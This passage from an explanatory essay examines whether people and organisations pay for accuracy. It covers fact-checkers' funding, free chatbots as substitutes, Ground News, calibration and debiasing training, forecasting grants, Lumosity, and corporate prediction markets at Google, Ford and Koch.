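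Peter Erdelyi, a media executive in Budapest, urged fact-checkers to look for more customers of this kind at their annual conference in June 2026. *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) lists his suggestions: monitoring misinformation for insurers, a guide for pharmacists whose customers have read false claims about medicines, and training for clinics. Only two or three of the 20 organisations he had studied survived on donations alone, and two of those were developing products for paying customers. Most of the successful organisations sold something to consumers or businesses. The sample is small, and it is better evidence of how organisations survive than of how much any customer values accuracy.

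### Chatbots as free fact-checkers

People can now ask an AI chatbot about almost any claim and get an immediate answer, often for free, whereas a fact-checking organisation can investigate only a few claims a day. Angie Drobnic Holan, the director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told the same conference that AI-generated summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business models.

A free substitute limits what people will pay for accuracy, even if they care a great deal about it. Suppose a reader would gain $1 from a fact-check and 80 cents from a chatbot's less reliable answer. If the chatbot is free, the reader will pay at most 20 cents for the fact-check. A publisher that charged 50 cents would lose the sale, even though the fact-check is worth $1 to the reader.

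Chatbots vary in how well they substitute for fact-checkers. Hibrid.info, a fact-checking organisation in Kosovo, asked the American chatbot ChatGPT, China's DeepSeek and Russia's Alice the same questions. ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the most consistently accurate, though they made occasional errors. Alice refused to answer more often and gave more ideologically slanted answers, especially on sensitive topics. The researchers also found that a user's location could affect the answers. Most users would have trouble noticing these differences because they see only the answer to their own question.

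AI companies rarely pay fact-checkers for their work. In 2025, 2.9% of fact-checking organisations had a formal agreement with an AI company, down from 5% in 2024. Some 62.8% left their websites open to the programs that AI companies use to collect text, 14.6% blocked them, and the rest were unsure. Only about a quarter required permission or payment from anyone who reused their work. A chatbot, like Community Notes, may therefore draw on fact-checks that someone else has funded.

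### Why so few readers pay

Fact-checkers often argue that the public wants what they produce. In its report for 2024, the network cites a survey in which nine in ten American adults said they personally check the news they read or watch, and concludes that audiences are "demanding" facts. But readers provide only a small share of fact-checkers' revenue, which could mean that most of them do not value fact-checks much.

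The other explanation is that a fact-check is close to what economists call a public good, something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who don't pay. A publisher can put an article behind a paywall, but anyone who reads it can repeat the verdict. A paywall would also defeat much of the purpose, since the people who most need a correction often already believe the rumour and would not pay to be told it is false.

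If a fact-check costs $500 to produce and 20,000 readers would each gain 5 cents from it, it is worth producing because the total benefit is $1,000. But hardly anyone would bother to enter their card details to pay 5 cents. If each reader would gain only 1 cent, the total benefit is $200 and the fact-check is not worth its cost. In both cases the publisher would have many readers and no revenue from them, so the survey's figures on paywalls and donations can't show whether fact-checks are worth producing.

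Fact-checks are free partly on principle, but also because fact-checkers have better prospects of getting money from a platform or foundation than from readers. Many would like to be paid. When the network asked its members in early 2025 whether they would contribute to Meta's Community Notes, 41.4% said they would do so only if the work was funded, and 14.3% were open to doing it without funding. Competition also keeps the price down, because a publisher that charged for a verdict would have to compete with hundreds that don't.

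The newsletter experiments avoid the public-good problem because the offer was free. The small average effect for MSNBC stories suggests that demand is weak, at least among American voters reading about politics on their own side. The Mexican students were more interested in checks when correct answers earned them money, which fits Erdelyi's advice to look for customers who lose money when they or the people they serve are misinformed.

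Publishers can also charge for material that is more useful than the verdict. Indicator, the publication that ran the analysis of Instagram posts, let everyone read the 3% figure but reserved the full dataset and methodology for paying members. Researchers or a platform's safety team might use the data in their work, but a casual reader needs only the figure. A direct test of ordinary readers' demand requires a product that charges them, such as Ground News, an app that labels the political slant of news coverage.

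## Ground News, calibration training and debiasing apps

Ground News is an app and website that shows how left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets cover the same event. It sells subscriptions to people who want to spot bias in the press. Calibration and debiasing tools instead measure the user's own errors. People tend to think they are less biased than their peers, which psychologists call the bias blind spot, so an app that shows customers other people's bias should be easier to sell than one that shows them their own.

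### How Ground News rates the news

*The Business of Balance* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes a typical Ground News page. The top story on September 3, 2025 was Florida's decision to end school vaccine mandates. The page listed 69 articles, 55% of them from outlets in the centre, 37% from the left and 5% from the right. A coloured bar showed the split, next to an AI-written summary.

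Ground News gives these labels to outlets rather than individual articles, so a careful article in a strongly partisan newspaper gets the same label as a misleading one in that newspaper. It averages the ratings from AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check and places the result on a seven-point scale from left to right (Bram, 2024, *Beyond partisan filters*).

AllSides rates outlets using panels of trained reviewers and surveys in which ordinary people rate articles without knowing the source. According to AllSides' *Editorial Philosophy*, each panellist gives the outlet a number from −6 (furthest left) to +6 (furthest right). AllSides averages the numbers separately for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning panellists, then averages the three results.

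Suppose three panellists on the left rate an outlet +2, +3 and +4, one in the centre rates it 0, and two on the right rate it −1 and +1. The group averages are 3, 0 and 0, so the outlet's score is their average, +1. A simple average of all six ratings would be +1.5, because there are more panellists on the left. Averaging by group stops the largest group from dominating. The score measures where people think an outlet stands and doesn't measure whether its reports are true.

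Ground News also rates outlets for factuality, using scores from Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes. Media Bias/Fact Check relies on human fact-checkers. Ad Fontes began with teams of three analysts (one each from the left, right and centre) and later trained an AI model on their reviews. Readers can see the political labels for free but must pay for the factuality ratings.

Most of the organisations behind these ratings apparently earn nothing from Ground News. Ad Fontes told CJR that Ground News pays for its ratings. AllSides said that Ground News uses its ratings without payment or formal permission, and Media Bias/Fact Check said it had no agreement with the company. Ground News declined to comment. A bias rating is as easy to copy as a fact-checker's verdict, so another company may profit from it instead of the organisation that produced it. AllSides, which has published its own left,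 centre and right news summaries since 2012, said in 2025 that it was not yet profitable.

### What Ground News subscribers are buying

Ground News had more than 250,000 readers and 30,000 paying subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every eight or nine readers, according to *Walk in Someone Else's News* (2022), an Online News Association conference session. Harleen Kaur, the chief executive of Ground News, told the start-up incubator Velocity in *New product feature launch* that the company had adjusted its free product for 14 months before it could confidently market to paying customers.

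No reliable figure exists for how many people subscribe to Ground News today. The company refused to give CJR one, and app-tracking firms' estimates of its revenue conflict too widely to use. The site had just under eight million visits in July 2025, and earlier that year the app reached first place among free news apps on Apple's App Store, but these figures measure interest in Ground News, not how many people pay for it.

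Ground News charges for its factuality ratings, but its subscriptions are not a clean test of demand for accuracy, because subscribers get other features too and some may never look at the ratings. One regular reader told CJR that Ground News makes it clear where the partisan lines on an issue will be. That is useful information about what other people think, like the warnings about rumours that Logically sold to companies.

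Some readers may also enjoy seeing the other side's bias exposed. Ground News advertises through YouTubers with opposing politics, including the left-wing commentator Adam Conover and the far-right channel PaxTube. Both audiences can take the promise of unbiased news as criticism of their opponents' media. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who founded the American site FactCheck.org, told CJR that people who ask for unbiased news mean "news I don't recognize as biased". Her explanation could plausibly apply to the newsletter experiments too, although some Biden voters in those experiments preferred the fact-checked version of a friendly channel.

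To test whether the app changes its users' views, Bram ran an experiment in July 2021 with the Blindspot Report, a weekly Ground News newsletter about stories that one political side has largely ignored. About 115,000 people received it, not all of them paying customers. Bram prepared two versions with different stories and surveyed readers the day before the newsletter went out and again starting the day after. The final sample was 1,234 people.

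The stories about the origins of COVID-19, vaccine misinformation and leaked papers on Russian interference in an American election did not change readers' opinions. The fourth story reported that the Biden administration would turn back refugees who fled Cuba by sea. After reading it, Republicans became more supportive of admitting the refugees, and Democrats saw less difference between the two parties on the issue. When Bram looked only at the 642 people who had definitely opened the newsletter, the change among Republicans just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

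These readers had chosen a newsletter meant to challenge them, so they should have been easier to persuade than most people. But the experiment lasted only a week, and it measured opinions rather than knowledge. Somebody can learn a new fact about refugee policy without changing their view of it. On average, readers said the newsletter helped them notice other people's biases and their own. Subscribers who feel that way may well renew, whether or not their beliefs have become more accurate.

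### A calibration exercise

A calibration exercise gives users a score that they can't easily explain away. They answer questions, such as whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and rate their confidence in each answer from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). The program then compares their confidence with how often they were right.

A well-calibrated user who answers four questions with 60% confidence and six with 90% confidence would, on average, get 7.8 of the ten right.

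| Stated confidence | Answers | Expected right | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 6 | 5.4 | 4 |
| All | 10 | 7.8 | 6 |

The user's average confidence was 78%, but 60% of the answers were right, so the user was overconfident by 18 percentage points. Confident mistakes raise the Brier score the most. Each wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81 to the total, while each right one adds 0.01. At 60%, a wrong answer adds 0.36 and a right one 0.16. The total for the ten answers is 2.70, and the Brier score is the average, 0.27. Lower scores are better, and a user who gave 50% confidence every time would have scored 0.25.

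The user can improve the score without learning more about rivers. The same answers would have scored 0.234 if the user had said 50% for the first four and 70% for the other six. Calibration training tries to teach this adjustment by repeating the exercise with feedback.

Ten questions are too few to tell reliably whether a user is well calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated person who gives six answers at 90% confidence will get four or fewer right about 11% of the time. Bad luck would not plausibly explain getting only 40 out of 60 right at the same confidence. Useful feedback therefore takes dozens of questions, and much of the early feedback is likely to be unwelcome.

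### What training achieves

The strongest evidence that training improves forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university research team that competed in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. After the first two years, Mellers (2014) reported that training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together improved calibration and the ability to tell events that would happen from those that would not.

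Each year the project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course of up to an hour. The course taught them to start with how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates and watch for common biases. The volunteers then spent about nine months making forecasts, choosing among 100 to 150 questions such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a given date.

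Volunteers who had taken the course in probability had better Brier scores than the untrained group, by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Each comparison covered between 213 and 399 people who had attempted more than 30 questions. People who had taken part in an earlier year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. In the fourth year, trained volunteers recorded which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparisons with similar past events were more accurate, but those that relied on the course's political science lessons were not.

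An app can apparently produce some of the same benefit without a teacher. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, followed 153 business students who made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the app's more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores, even though the training was not about football. The researchers call the result a proof of concept because the effect was modest and no earlier study had reported anything similar.

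Other training targets particular biases. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested computer games in which players investigate a mystery, such as a neighbour's disappearance in one game, and make decisions that tend to bring out a bias. At the end of each level, players get an explanation of the biases, feedback on how biased their own decisions were, and practice. The researchers randomly assigned people to play a game for about an hour or watch a half-hour training video on the same biases.

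The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already thinks) and the habit of blaming people's character for behaviour their situation explains. The second covered three other biases, including anchoring, where the first number a person sees influences their estimate too much. In all, 481 people completed the training, and about four-fifths of them took a later test online. The table shows how much their bias scores fell from the level before training.

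| Experiment | Training | Immediately | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (follow-up after 8 weeks) | Game | 46% | 35% |
| First (follow-up after 8 weeks) | Video | 19% | 20% |
| Second (follow-up after 12 weeks) | Game | 32% | 24% |
| Second (follow-up after 12 weeks) | Video | 26% | 19% |

These are large effects for a single session, but every participant received some training, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from taking similar tests more than once. The comparison between games and videos is more reliable. Immediately after training, people who had watched a video were better at recognising and naming biases than those who had played a game, yet they committed more of them. Customers who finish a course knowing the names of many biases may therefore overestimate how much it has helped them.

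A later study, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), compared trained and untrained students on a business case that they didn't know was part of the research. The tempting choice, to enter a risky race, fitted the hypothesis they were likely to start with. Students who had already played a debiasing game were 29% less likely to make that choice than those who hadn't. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, the effect was as strong after 43 days or more as after 11. The trained students were also less confident in their decisions, which may have been appropriate but makes such training hard to advertise.

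None of these experiments tested whether anyone would pay for an hour of training that works. The Good Judgment Project gave its forecasters up to $250 a year in gift certificates, and Morewedge and colleagues paid people $30 for the training session and $30 for the follow-up. Researchers usually pay participants, so these payments don't prove that nobody would train for free.

### Who pays for training

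Good Judgment Inc, a company that grew out of the research project, sells training mainly to organisations. It also sells subscriptions to forecasts by its "Superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Workshops* describes courses lasting from 45 minutes to eight hours. The longer ones include practice in teams and help with turning a vague worry into a question whose answer can be checked against events. Clients can also get continued training and feedback on their forecasts, and can pay extra for a private forecasting platform.

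Good Judgment advertises that 45 minutes of debiasing training can improve accuracy by 6–11% when active forecasting follows, which is in line with the tournament results. The follow-up matters because employees who never make another forecast after a workshop can't tell whether it worked. The company also promises better teamwork and a simpler process. In the testimonial it prints, the head of an association of risk analysts reports "nothing but excitement and appreciation" and praises the chance to spend a morning debating problems, but she doesn't mention accuracy. The brochure gives no prices or client numbers, so we can't tell from it which of these benefits persuades clients to pay.

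A simplified calculation shows why organisations are the more natural customers. Suppose someone repeatedly decides whether to insure against a $1,000 loss, and the insurance is equally likely to cost any amount from nothing to $1,000. If they think the loss has a 30% chance, they will buy whenever the price is below $300. When the loss happens, going without insurance at higher prices costs them $245 more than if they had known the future, averaged across all possible prices (half of 0.7 squared, times $1,000). When it doesn't happen, unnecessary insurance costs them $45 on the same basis (half of 0.3 squared, times $1,000). Their mistakes therefore cost an average of half their Brier score times $1,000 per decision.

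With a Brier score of 0.20, mistakes cost $100 per decision. Training that improves the score by 10%, to 0.18, saves $10 per decision. A household that makes five such decisions a year would save $50, while a company that makes 5,000 would save $50,000. These savings depend on improvement in a forecasting tournament carrying over to everyday decisions, which the experiments only partly support. Even if it does, an individual would gain little from a paid course, especially when good alternatives are free.

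Clearer Thinking, a website with tools for better decisions, offers a free calibration game. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, funded the game's development to train its own staff, then opened it to the public. Sage, a non-profit that depends on grants, offers a free calibration quiz and Fatebook, a tool for recording predictions and scoring them later. A similar paid app would have to be much better than these, for the same reason that fact-checkers struggle to compete with free chatbots.

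Open Philanthropy's decision to fund the calibration game is evidence of demand for accuracy, since a grant-maker loses money when its staff are overconfident about which projects will succeed. The people who now play the game for free have shown that they will spend some time on it, but not that they would pay for it.

### The dispute over forecasting grants

In 2026 a forecaster who had ranked first for about a year on Manifold, a prediction site, argued that philanthropists should stop funding forecasting. The forecaster estimated that funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting research, platforms and tournaments as well as training and apps. Millions went to Sage and to Metaculus, a forecasting website, and tens of millions to the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make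 forecasts more useful to decision-makers.

The critic mainly complained that nobody could point to clearly better decisions resulting from forecasting. In contrast, the same movement could count hens freed from cages and malaria deaths prevented. The critic added that if forecasts were very useful, most of the money would go to teams of forecasters or to answering important questions, not to building more platforms. The critic suggested that forecasting had become part of the movement's culture because people enjoy it as a game and feel productive doing it.

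The institute's chief executive replied that much of its influence was confidential. It had informed AI companies' policies on when increasingly capable models need stronger safeguards, and had advised senior US national security officials. Coefficient Giving had commissioned research from it to guide grants. One partly public example was the institute's tournament on threats to human survival, which had helped to inspire Coefficient Giving's call for better tests of AI systems. The chief executive thought the fairest comparison was with think tanks, whose effects are also spread out and hard to measure.

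The reply's author conceded that the work had fallen far short of long-held hopes, and that both experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress. Another participant objected that almost all the examples concerned AI, so funders should compare forecasting with other ways to spend money on AI safety. The same critic warned that people who work in forecasting have a personal interest in believing it is useful.

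The critic is right that, on the public evidence, the grants have led to little visible use. Confidential advice may have been valuable, but outsiders can't verify that, and advice can be sought without improving a decision. The argument that useful forecasts would attract more money is weaker than it looks, because a government department that would benefit from a forecast may have no budget for it, or may prefer not to have a written probability that could later embarrass it. The research that Coefficient Giving commissioned for its own grants is better evidence of demand, because the payer also used the forecasts. But Coefficient Giving is a major donor to the field and may also have wanted to support the institute.

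### Lumosity and the feeling of improvement

Many people have paid to train their minds when the advertising was attractive enough. The American company Lumos Labs sold Lumosity, a set of short games that it said would exercise memory, attention and other abilities. Subscriptions ranged from $14.95 for a month to $299.95 for a lifetime. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, the company claimed that the games could improve performance at work and school and protect against memory loss in old age.

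In January 2016 the commission announced that Lumos Labs would pay $2 million to settle charges that it lacked the scientific evidence for these claims. The settlement included a $50 million judgment, but the commission suspended all but that $2 million because of the company's financial condition. Lumos Labs also had to tell subscribers on automatic renewal about the case and give them an easy way to cancel.

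Lumosity shows that people will pay for a product that promises to improve their minds, even without good evidence that it works. It is only an indirect guide to the market for calibration training, because it did not promise more accurate beliefs. Its subscribers could also see their game scores rise with practice, which feels like progress even if their memory at work is no better. People who start calibration training are more likely to see a low score and a list of confident mistakes.

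The case does not prove that customers wanted only the feeling of improvement. The company advertised its product as having real benefits, presumably because it expected that claim to attract buyers, and people who believed the advertisements were trying to buy improvement. The notice to subscribers was a better test because it told them the evidence was weak and made it easy to leave. Anyone who read it and stayed was probably paying for enjoyment or reassurance, while those who left might have wanted the promised benefits or might have forgotten they were still paying.

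To separate these motives, a company could run a randomised trial, offering the same calibration app at the same price but telling only half of its potential customers how much the training had improved other users' Brier scores. If sales hardly differed between the two groups, customers would not be buying the app for its proven accuracy. Some companies and government agencies, which suffer from their staff's mistakes, have not only bought workshops but also set up internal prediction markets, where employees' forecasts compete directly with their managers' views.

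## Prediction markets inside companies and governments

An organisation runs an internal prediction market for its own staff and managers, to collect knowledge that employees have but don't pass on. An engineer may know that a project will be late but not want to tell the manager who promised it on time. In an anonymous market, the engineer can bet that the project will miss its deadline, and senior managers can see the warning in the price.

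Over a hundred companies had tried prediction markets by 2009, when a journal published the special issue *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets*. Most seem to have stopped. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a 2021 review by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland for the lending company Upstart, found that companies usually gave up after an initial trial. This is surprising, because an organisation suffers the consequences of its own bad decisions.

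### From question to payout

The organisers of a prediction market start with a question that has a deadline and a checkable answer, such as whether Google will launch chat within Gmail by the end of the quarter. "Should we invest in this technology?" would not work, because no later event would settle it. Google lets any employee propose a question for the market it launched in 2020, and moderators correct the badly written ones, according to Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday*.

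Participants usually receive play money, which they use to buy contracts that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) explains that Google's software pairs employees who think the current probability is too low with others who think it is too high. In a smaller company, an employee may find nobody to trade with, so many companies use an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade and raises its price as people buy.

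Most of these programs build on a formula by the economist Robin Hanson. For a yes-or-no question, the price in dollars is 1 / (1 + e^(−q/b)). Here q is the number of "yes" contracts that traders have bought minus the number they have sold, e is about 2.718, and b controls how much trading it takes to move the price. Before anyone trades, the price is 50 cents.

An engineer who thinks the event has a 70% chance can buy about 85 contracts, for $51 in total, before the price reaches 70 cents. Further contracts would cost more than the engineer thinks they are worth, so it makes sense to stop there. The engineer gains $34 if the event happens and loses the $51 if it doesn't. Anyone who thinks 70% is too high can expect to profit by selling, which pushes the price back down.

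After the deadline, an administrator checks the answer and the program pays the winners. Google's first market, which ran from 2005 to 2007, converted play money into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 a quarter. Each extra unit of play money improved a trader's odds by the same amount, so traders had less reason to gamble on long shots than if a single prize had gone to the richest trader. The 2020 market rewards good forecasters with badges, places on a leaderboard and more influence over the price.

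### Google, Ford and Koch

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied Google's first prediction market and the markets at Ford and Koch Industries, an American company that refines oil and makes chemicals and paper products. Cowgill had helped create Google's market while working there.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
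| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and design | Hand-picked experts |
| Main subjects | Company goals, outside news, fun questions | Weekly sales, new car features | The economy, commodity prices, politics |
| Rewards | Raffle | Lottery for $100 gift certificates | Recognition only |

The researchers compared the markets with in-house forecasts using mean squared error, the average squared gap between forecast and result. The Brier score applies the same idea to probabilities. Ford employs experts to forecast weekly sales so it can buy parts and plan production. Google and Koch had no official forecasts, but they had asked experts to divide the possible results into equally likely ranges or to name a halfway point. The researchers worked out the experts' forecasts from those figures.

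| Market | Reduction in squared error compared with experts | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, vehicle sales | 26% | 0.104 |
| Google, demand for products | 27% | 0.00004 |
| Koch, economic figures (ranges) | 8% | 0.002 |
| Koch, economic figures (halfway points) | 9% | 0.002 |

Ford is the toughest test of a prediction market against experts, because its experts' forecasts mattered to the business. An expert who sketched out ranges for a market at Google may not have tried as hard. But the Ford result rests on only 78 forecasts, covering six models over 13 weeks, and could be due to chance. Squaring the errors also makes the market's advantage sound larger than it is. If the experts typically missed by 1,000 vehicles, the market would have missed by about 860. The best combination of the two forecasts put most of the weight on the market but some on the experts, so Ford would not have gained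 by dismissing them.

The markets also had biases. Google's employees were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. Projects priced at a 50% chance of meeting their deadline had a real chance of about 25%, by the researchers' estimates. Employees who worked on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on good outcomes for it. Optimism also rose after Google's share price went up. After a 2% rise, prices for good outcomes were three to four percentage points higher, but the difference faded within days.

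Ford's traders overestimated how much focus groups would like new features, especially ones that employees themselves were lukewarm about. Koch's market had hardly any bias. Its questions were about things outside the company, such as the price of spandex in China, so participants had little reason to protect their own projects or a colleague's.

The biases at Google and in Ford's sales market had largely disappeared by the end of the period, as unsuccessful traders dropped out and experienced ones bet against the errors. The rules of Ford's market for features changed after about two weeks, too soon to tell whether the market would have improved.

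Some managers did use the results. Ford said in 2011 that trading in its market had helped it decide against a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner. At Google, a senior executive told a company meeting that employees had bet heavily against a goal to hire a new executive, which the company had missed for six quarters in a row. Managers then changed their plans and made the hire that quarter, though they might have done so anyway. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to choose at random which goals the markets covered, to test whether markets affected projects, but even Google had too few suitable goals for a meaningful test.

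The manager who started Koch's prediction market thought that colleagues were overconfident and wanted them to think in probabilities and confront their mistakes. Koch spent staff time to make its own people more accurate, and it kept the market going for almost five years.

### Why Inkling's clients left

Ford and Koch used software from Inkling Markets, which Adam Siegel co-founded in 2006. He started another forecasting company, Cultivate Labs, in 2014. Siegel says the two firms have worked with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks. He says no client cancelled because the forecasts weren't accurate enough, and that clients left because too few employees took part or because leaders didn't use the forecasts. Each problem makes the other worse, since employees have little reason to spend time on forecasts that nobody reads.

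Siegel has seen this more closely than almost anyone, but he is also a vendor with an interest in defending his product. Clients may give polite reasons for leaving, or may never have checked whether the forecasts were accurate. Independent interviews with former clients would help corroborate his account, and contract records would help even more. If clients with accurate markets were no more likely to renew than those with inaccurate ones, they probably weren't paying for accuracy.

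Some outside evidence supports Siegel. Google built its own software, and employees who spoke to Alexander about the 2020 market saw no sign that executives took much notice of it. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four companies where senior managers had a market shut down or limited after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure. But Inkling helped the researchers get their data, so some of the four companies may have been Siegel's clients.

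Earlier, in *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets*, Siegel blamed failed trials on frightened managers and low participation, as he does now, but also on questions that had no checkable answer or little value to the business. Trials were free, so they may have attracted less serious clients than paid contracts did. Still, Siegel's account of the cancellations does not rule out the possibility that leaders ignored accurate forecasts because the questions were useless.

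Even satisfied clients valued the markets for more than accuracy. Siegel told them that learning what employees expected could be just as useful, even if the employees were wrong. A global consumer products company, which had spent about a year overcoming managers' resistance, couldn't yet quantify the benefits. But it said that its commercial staff had learned more about its technology and that the market had improved camaraderie. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, valued the group's view of what was likely but said it had to keep promoting the market to busy employees.

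### Forecasts that threaten managers

Siegel thinks leaders ignore forecasts that would force them to admit a mistake or give up some control. Hanson, quoted by Yagudin and colleagues, makes a similar argument about hiring. A manager on a hiring committee may claim to want the best candidate for the company while looking for an ally. A market on which candidate would perform best would make this motive harder to hide.

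Managers may tolerate forecasts that could embarrass them as long as few people see them. A weak sales forecast can reflect badly on the head of sales, yet Ford has employed sales forecasters for many years. Ford keeps its official sales forecasts secret from most employees, whereas Google displayed market prices on the home page of its internal website. A manager can deal quietly with a bad forecast in a private report, but when the price is public, everyone can see that the plan is in trouble.

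Weather forecasts cause even less embarrassment because nobody in the company is responsible for the weather. Koch's long-running market also covered events outside the company, though its success may owe as much to the senior manager who started it and the small group of experts who took part. The argument from fear is therefore strongest for forecasts about a company's own projects, where employees are also most likely to know something that managers don't.

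Some reasons to close a market are more innocent. Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that managers may already know about a problem and not want to discourage the staff who are trying to fix it. A reliable forecast that an important project will fail could also count as inside information, which would restrict employees from trading the company's shares. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, gave this as the main difficulty with the company's first market, because the questions Google most wanted to ask, such as whether an acquisition would go through, were too sensitive to put to employees.

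Google's first prediction market wound down after its founders left and nobody knew what to do with it. It doesn't seem to have ended because managers felt threatened. Hewlett-Packard's market forecast printer sales better than the company's usual methods, but it also seems to have stopped when the company's collaboration with academics ended. If managers had found these markets valuable, someone would probably have taken them over.

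### Questions that cost too much

An accurate market may still not be worth running. Yagudin and colleagues give the example of 20 employees, paid between $50 and $500 an hour, who each spend one to four hours on a question. That costs between $1,000 and $40,000 in staff time. If the forecast has a 5% chance of changing a decision, and a better decision would save $100,000, the forecast is worth $5,000. The cheapest version of the market would then be worthwhile, but the most expensive would lose $35,000.

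Running the market also takes time and money. Siegel advised clients in 2009 to have one or two people spend 8 to 12 hours a week on it for the first three months. Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, says in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that a company normally spends at least six figures in total on software, prizes, a project leader and the time needed to write and check questions. Story also argues that most people don't enjoy forecasting. A company with 100,000 employees can rely on the hundred or so who do, but a small company may struggle to find enough participants.

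Questions that suit a market often aren't the ones a leader cares about. In Story's example, a leader wants to know how worried to be about North Korea, but forecasters prefer a question with a definite answer, such as whether the country will launch a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a certain date. A careful forecast of the launch may hardly affect what the leader does. A market also provides no warning of a danger that nobody has thought to ask about.

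This explanation fits the demand for sales forecasts well. A carmaker orders parts every week, so it can ask the same question each time and act on every answer. Software can also forecast sales from existing data at little extra cost per forecast, whereas a market needs more of its participants' time for each new question. Yagudin and colleagues mention People.ai, a sales software company that raised $100 million at a $1.1 billion valuation. This is only indirect evidence of demand for accuracy, since the money came from investors and sales software often has other features.

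More accurate weather forecasts can be hard to sell. WindBorne, an American start-up, uses balloons and an AI model to produce forecasts that are more accurate than those of government agencies. It raised $37 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $250 million, but *WindBorne raises $37M for AI weather forecasting* (Dina, 2026) describes selling the forecasts as the harder part. Customers can often use government forecasts for free, so they need to know what they would gain from the extra accuracy. An airline or energy company can work that out more easily than a board that wants to know whether a strategy will succeed.

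Costs can explain why so many markets faded away without anyone attacking them. They do not explain the cases where managers shut down a market because it forecast trouble. Those managers had already paid to set up the market, and the forecast they rejected concerned something important.

### Probabilities and explanations

Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years but has had little effect on institutions, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026). Its author, Dan Schwarz, built Google's 2020 prediction market and later worked at Metaculus. He argues that people looking for information about politics or technology want a story, some history and the chance to ask further questions, as well as accurate probabilities.

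Siegel similarly says that a 63% probability on a narrow question means little to senior leaders, who think in terms of a few possible futures, so his company now includes forecasts in a broader analysis. A former analyst at a research firm found that the best clients cared less about the published figure than about questioning the forecaster's assumptions. But clients also lost interest when the analyst declined to give a figure because the range of plausible outcomes was too wide, so they seem to have wanted both a number and an explanation.

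Explanations are more important for unusual business decisions than for routine ones. Businesses accept sales forecasts that are just numbers. A production planner can turn an expected sale of 5,000 trucks directly into an order for parts. A director who hears that a merger has a 63% chance of success has no similar rule for turning that number into a decision, and needs to know what could go wrong and whether the company can prevent it.

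Governments, which make many unusual decisions, have had no more success with internal prediction markets than companies have. The US intelligence community and British intelligence analysts have both tried them, but a former British Treasury official says both governments have since closed their markets. The official also says a minister's staff would probably send back advice containing a raw percentage because it was too technical. The official thinks numbers are most useful when they show that two people in a meeting disagree by 40 percentage points, which vague words such as "likely" can hide.

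Story cites research that attributes intelligence agencies' lack of interest to office politics, indifference to probabilities and ignorance of how accurate the markets are. Story finds these reasons too flattering to forecasters, because they put all the blame on the customer. Buying procedures can also stop an agency that wants better forecasts from becoming a customer. Siegel says that a company may need former senior officials just to arrange a meeting with an American agency, and that contracts can then take months or prove impossible. The former Treasury official had interest from both the Bank of England and a training team that serves 50,000 British officials, but couldn't find the money to last through the purchasing process.

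Several of these critics also sell alternatives. Story promotes the Swift Centre, which combines forecasts with written comments from experienced forecasters, and Schwarz runs an AI forecasting company. Their views deserve some weight because they have spent years trying to interest organisations in forecasts, but client renewals would be better evidence that organisations needed explanations as well as forecasts.

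### Outside forecasters and AI

Google appears to still have an internal market, since Schwarz in 2026 described the one he built in 2020 as its "current" market. By late 2021, more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions on it. The most common use Alexander heard of was judging when staff would have to return to the office after the COVID-19 pandemic. Those employees had a practical reason to want an accurate answer, but they didn't have to pay for it.

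An organisation that wants a forecast about the wider world can use an outside service instead of running its own market. In 2021, Yagudin and colleagues estimated that a tournament or a large set of questions on Metaculus would cost about $1,000 to $5,000, and that attracting traders to a question on Polymarket, a public prediction market, would cost $500 to $3,000. They described Good Judgment as much more expensive but more consistent, and recommended that Upstart consider outside services like these instead of a general internal market. The Metaculus and Polymarket figures are far below Story's six-figure estimate, but outside forecasters don't have employees' inside knowledge, such as whether a project is running late.

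AI companies such as Mantic and Schwarz's FutureSearch now offer forecasts as well. FutureSearch, which provides AI forecasters and researchers, entered AI systems in a play-money prediction market in January 2024. The systems did better than most of the human traders, even though they used models that are now long out of date.

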